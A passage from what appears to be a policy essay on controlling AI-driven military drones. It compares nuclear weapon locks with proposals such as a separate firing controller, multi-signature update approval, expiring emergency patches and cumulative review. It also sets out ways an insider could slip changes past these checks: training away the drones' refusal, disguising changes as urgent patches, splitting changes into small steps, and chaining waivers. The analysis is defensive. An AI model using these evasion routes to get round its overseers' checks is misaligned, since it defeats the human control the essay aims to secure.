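Many nuclear weapons also have a permissive action link, which Bellovin (2004) describes as a cryptographic combination lock. The order to install the locks dates from June 1962, originally to stop allies from using American weapons without permission. They also guard against terrorists, enemy countries and rogue American troops. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) treats such locks as one part of controlling a weapon's use, alongside operating procedures, security and safety rules. The drones' chip would need similar support, because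 a lock on software doesn't stop anyone from giving the drones a bad order that their approved rules allow.

The comparison fails when the danger comes from the head of government. Under the Department of Defense's nuclear policy, the president alone can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. The two keys and the coded locks stop a crew from acting without the president, but they were never meant to stop the president. The home refusal is partly meant to stop the head of government.

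Nuclear controls also treat a failure to fire as safe. The Department of the Air Force's software manual says that a lost launch signal is generally a reliability problem, not a safety problem. That makes sense for a nuclear bomb, but less so for drones covering soldiers, who could lose that cover if the software shuts down over a suspicious file.

The biggest practical difference is how often the software changes. The manual requires programme offices to keep updates to critical components to a minimum. For critical nuclear software, it forbids continuous delivery, in which frequent updates go out after mostly automated checks. An armed force that retrains its models every week couldn't follow that rule for all of a drone's software.

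But the Air Force allows continuous delivery for non-critical software if a weapon isolates its critical parts. Though the critical software may send information out, it must not process anything the frequently updated software sends.

The ministry could copy this arrangement by giving each drone a small, separate controller that blocks weapon release inside the country's borders. The controller would get its position from its own receiver and take no instructions from the AI model. Programmers could then update the model every week without touching the controller, and the drones still couldn't fire inside the country even if the engineer trained away the model's refusal. The flood request would also be much less frightening. The rule would be plain text in the ministry's own equipment, as Wei and Shu want, but a technician would need three signatures to change it.

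A separate controller can enforce rules that depend on a map. A rule against attacking unarmed crowds depends on what the model recognises in its camera images, so the controller would need a model of its own to enforce it. The ministry would also have to protect the controller against anyone feeding it a false satellite position.

### Speed and urgent updates

The strongest practical objection to a separate approval is that enemies may adapt faster than changes can be approved. If an enemy starts using new decoys on Monday, soldiers may need drones that recognise the decoys by Wednesday. An approval process that takes three weeks would lead to deaths, and commanders would soon find ways around it.

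Grading reduces the delay, because most updates don't need three senior people. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a unit makes 50 updates a year. If 44 need four hours of checking each, five need 80 hours each, and one needs 400, the total is 976 hours, or a little over half of a specialist's working year. Giving all 50 the strictest check would take 20,000 hours, or a year's work for about eleven specialists. An update for spotting decoys could go through the lightest check overnight, as long as it passed the standard tests of whom and what the drones attack.

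CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), an essay by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, argues that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a culture that resists change are slowing the US military's adoption of AI, rather than rules. Scharre also says that methods for making sure AI works will have to catch up. His argument is only partly reassuring about a separate approval requirement, because the approval office could easily become another slow bureaucracy.

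Scharre's example of the Patriot missile system is a better reply. The Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and after the second the US military effectively took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. A bad failure can therefore put a system out of use for longer than a review would take. But the Patriot's crews had not understood its automation, and a check on software updates might not have helped them.

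Urgent patches also make it easier to hide a rule change. The engineer could wait for a real security flaw and send the navigation fix late at night, when the approver is tired and knows that delay leaves the drones open to hackers. The ministry can limit what an emergency patch may replace. If the flaw is in the radio software, the fingerprints of the weights, instructions and filters should still match the approved ones, and the chip can reject the patch if they don't. A patch that has to replace the weights should at least go through the standard tests of the drones' refusals before anyone loads it.

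An emergency change could also expire. One approver could sign it for 72 hours, after which the drones would return to the last fully approved version unless two more people had signed. The person who wants the change then has to persuade others to keep it, and nobody has to act to remove it. The chip would need a clock that a unit can't reset, or it could count flight hours instead. If the earlier version has a dangerous security flaw, the drones should stay on the ground until a sound version is ready.

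A coup could succeed overnight, before a temporary change expires, so a single approver should never be able to loosen the home refusal, even for an hour. The flood request would still need three signatures, but the ministry could get them 99% of the time if the approvers were available as often as assumed in the calculation.

### Split changes and routine waivers

A plotter could avoid close review by splitting one large change into many small ones. For example, if moving the drones' outer boundary by less than 5 km gets only the lightest check, someone who moved it 3 km every week would shift it 60 km in 20 weeks without triggering a closer look.

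Cumulative review solves this by comparing each new version with the last one that received a full review, instead of last week's. The second move would then bring the total to 6 km and trigger the stricter check. The Department of the Air Force has a similar rule for nuclear software, which lets its Safety Center require more testing because of changes accumulated over several releases.

A plotter could also spread a change across several parts of the system. One update might add a new word for "hostile crowd" to the model's training, and another might edit the instructions so that the drones treat hostile crowds as invaders. Each update might look harmless alone. The Air Force refuses to certify pieces of critical nuclear software separately, because pieces that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Testers should likewise run the drones' refusal tests on the complete system that will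 fly.

Cumulative review also has a weakness, because each completed full review resets the comparison to the new version. If approvers look closely only at the latest update, they may accept earlier changes totalling 60 km without noticing. The request should therefore list everything that has changed since the last full review, and the signatures should cover the whole list.

Waivers are harder to deal with because the people who grant them usually have good reasons. If the ministry's waivers lasted 30 days and anyone could renew them, about twelve signatures a year would suspend the approval process permanently.

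Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not define urgency, but the department's stricter nuclear policy allows departures from established procedures only in an emergency. It defines an emergency as an unexpected event, such as an accident or combat, that may demand immediate action, so a shortage known about for six months would not qualify.

A definition still depends on someone applying it honestly, so the ministry should also make waivers harder to repeat. A second waiver for the same change could require a different approver, and a third could require a full review. The chip could enforce the waivers' expiry dates, and legislators could receive a monthly count of waivers. A rising count might mean that units are abusing the process, or equally that the ordinary checks are too slow and the ministry should speed them up.

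### When a veto protects a bad rule

An approval process can also keep a bad rule in force. For example, the drones' map might wrongly place an allied base inside the home country, causing them to refuse to defend it. If every approver has to sign the correction, one stubborn or compromised person can block it. With five approvers and an independent 10% chance that each wrongly refuses, requiring all five signatures would block a good change 41% of the time, while requiring any three would block it 0.86% of the time. This is another reason to require three signatures rather than five.

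Tightening a rule shouldn't need three signatures, and nuclear systems already make tightening a rule easier than loosening one. An operator can cancel a pending launch or release with one action, but the final step needs two separate human confirmations. To allow a quick stop, Davidson and colleagues suggest giving autonomous weapons a hard-coded remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI model's judgement.

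The officer who orders tighter rules in an emergency shouldn't be able to renew them alone, because someone plotting a coup could use the same procedure to ground drones that might defend the government.

The hardest case is a system that was wrong from the start. Suppose a president had the drones built to put presidential orders above the law, and the ministry approved them. A later government would want to remove that rule, but it would need three signatures under the strictest check because the change affects whom the drones obey. If the old president had appointed all five approvers, they could block the change long after the president had left office. Staggered terms would help, as would letting the legislature overrule a refusal by passing a law. Even so, the ministry should examine the first version at least as strictly as any later change, because the approval process will make whatever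 rules it contains hard to change.
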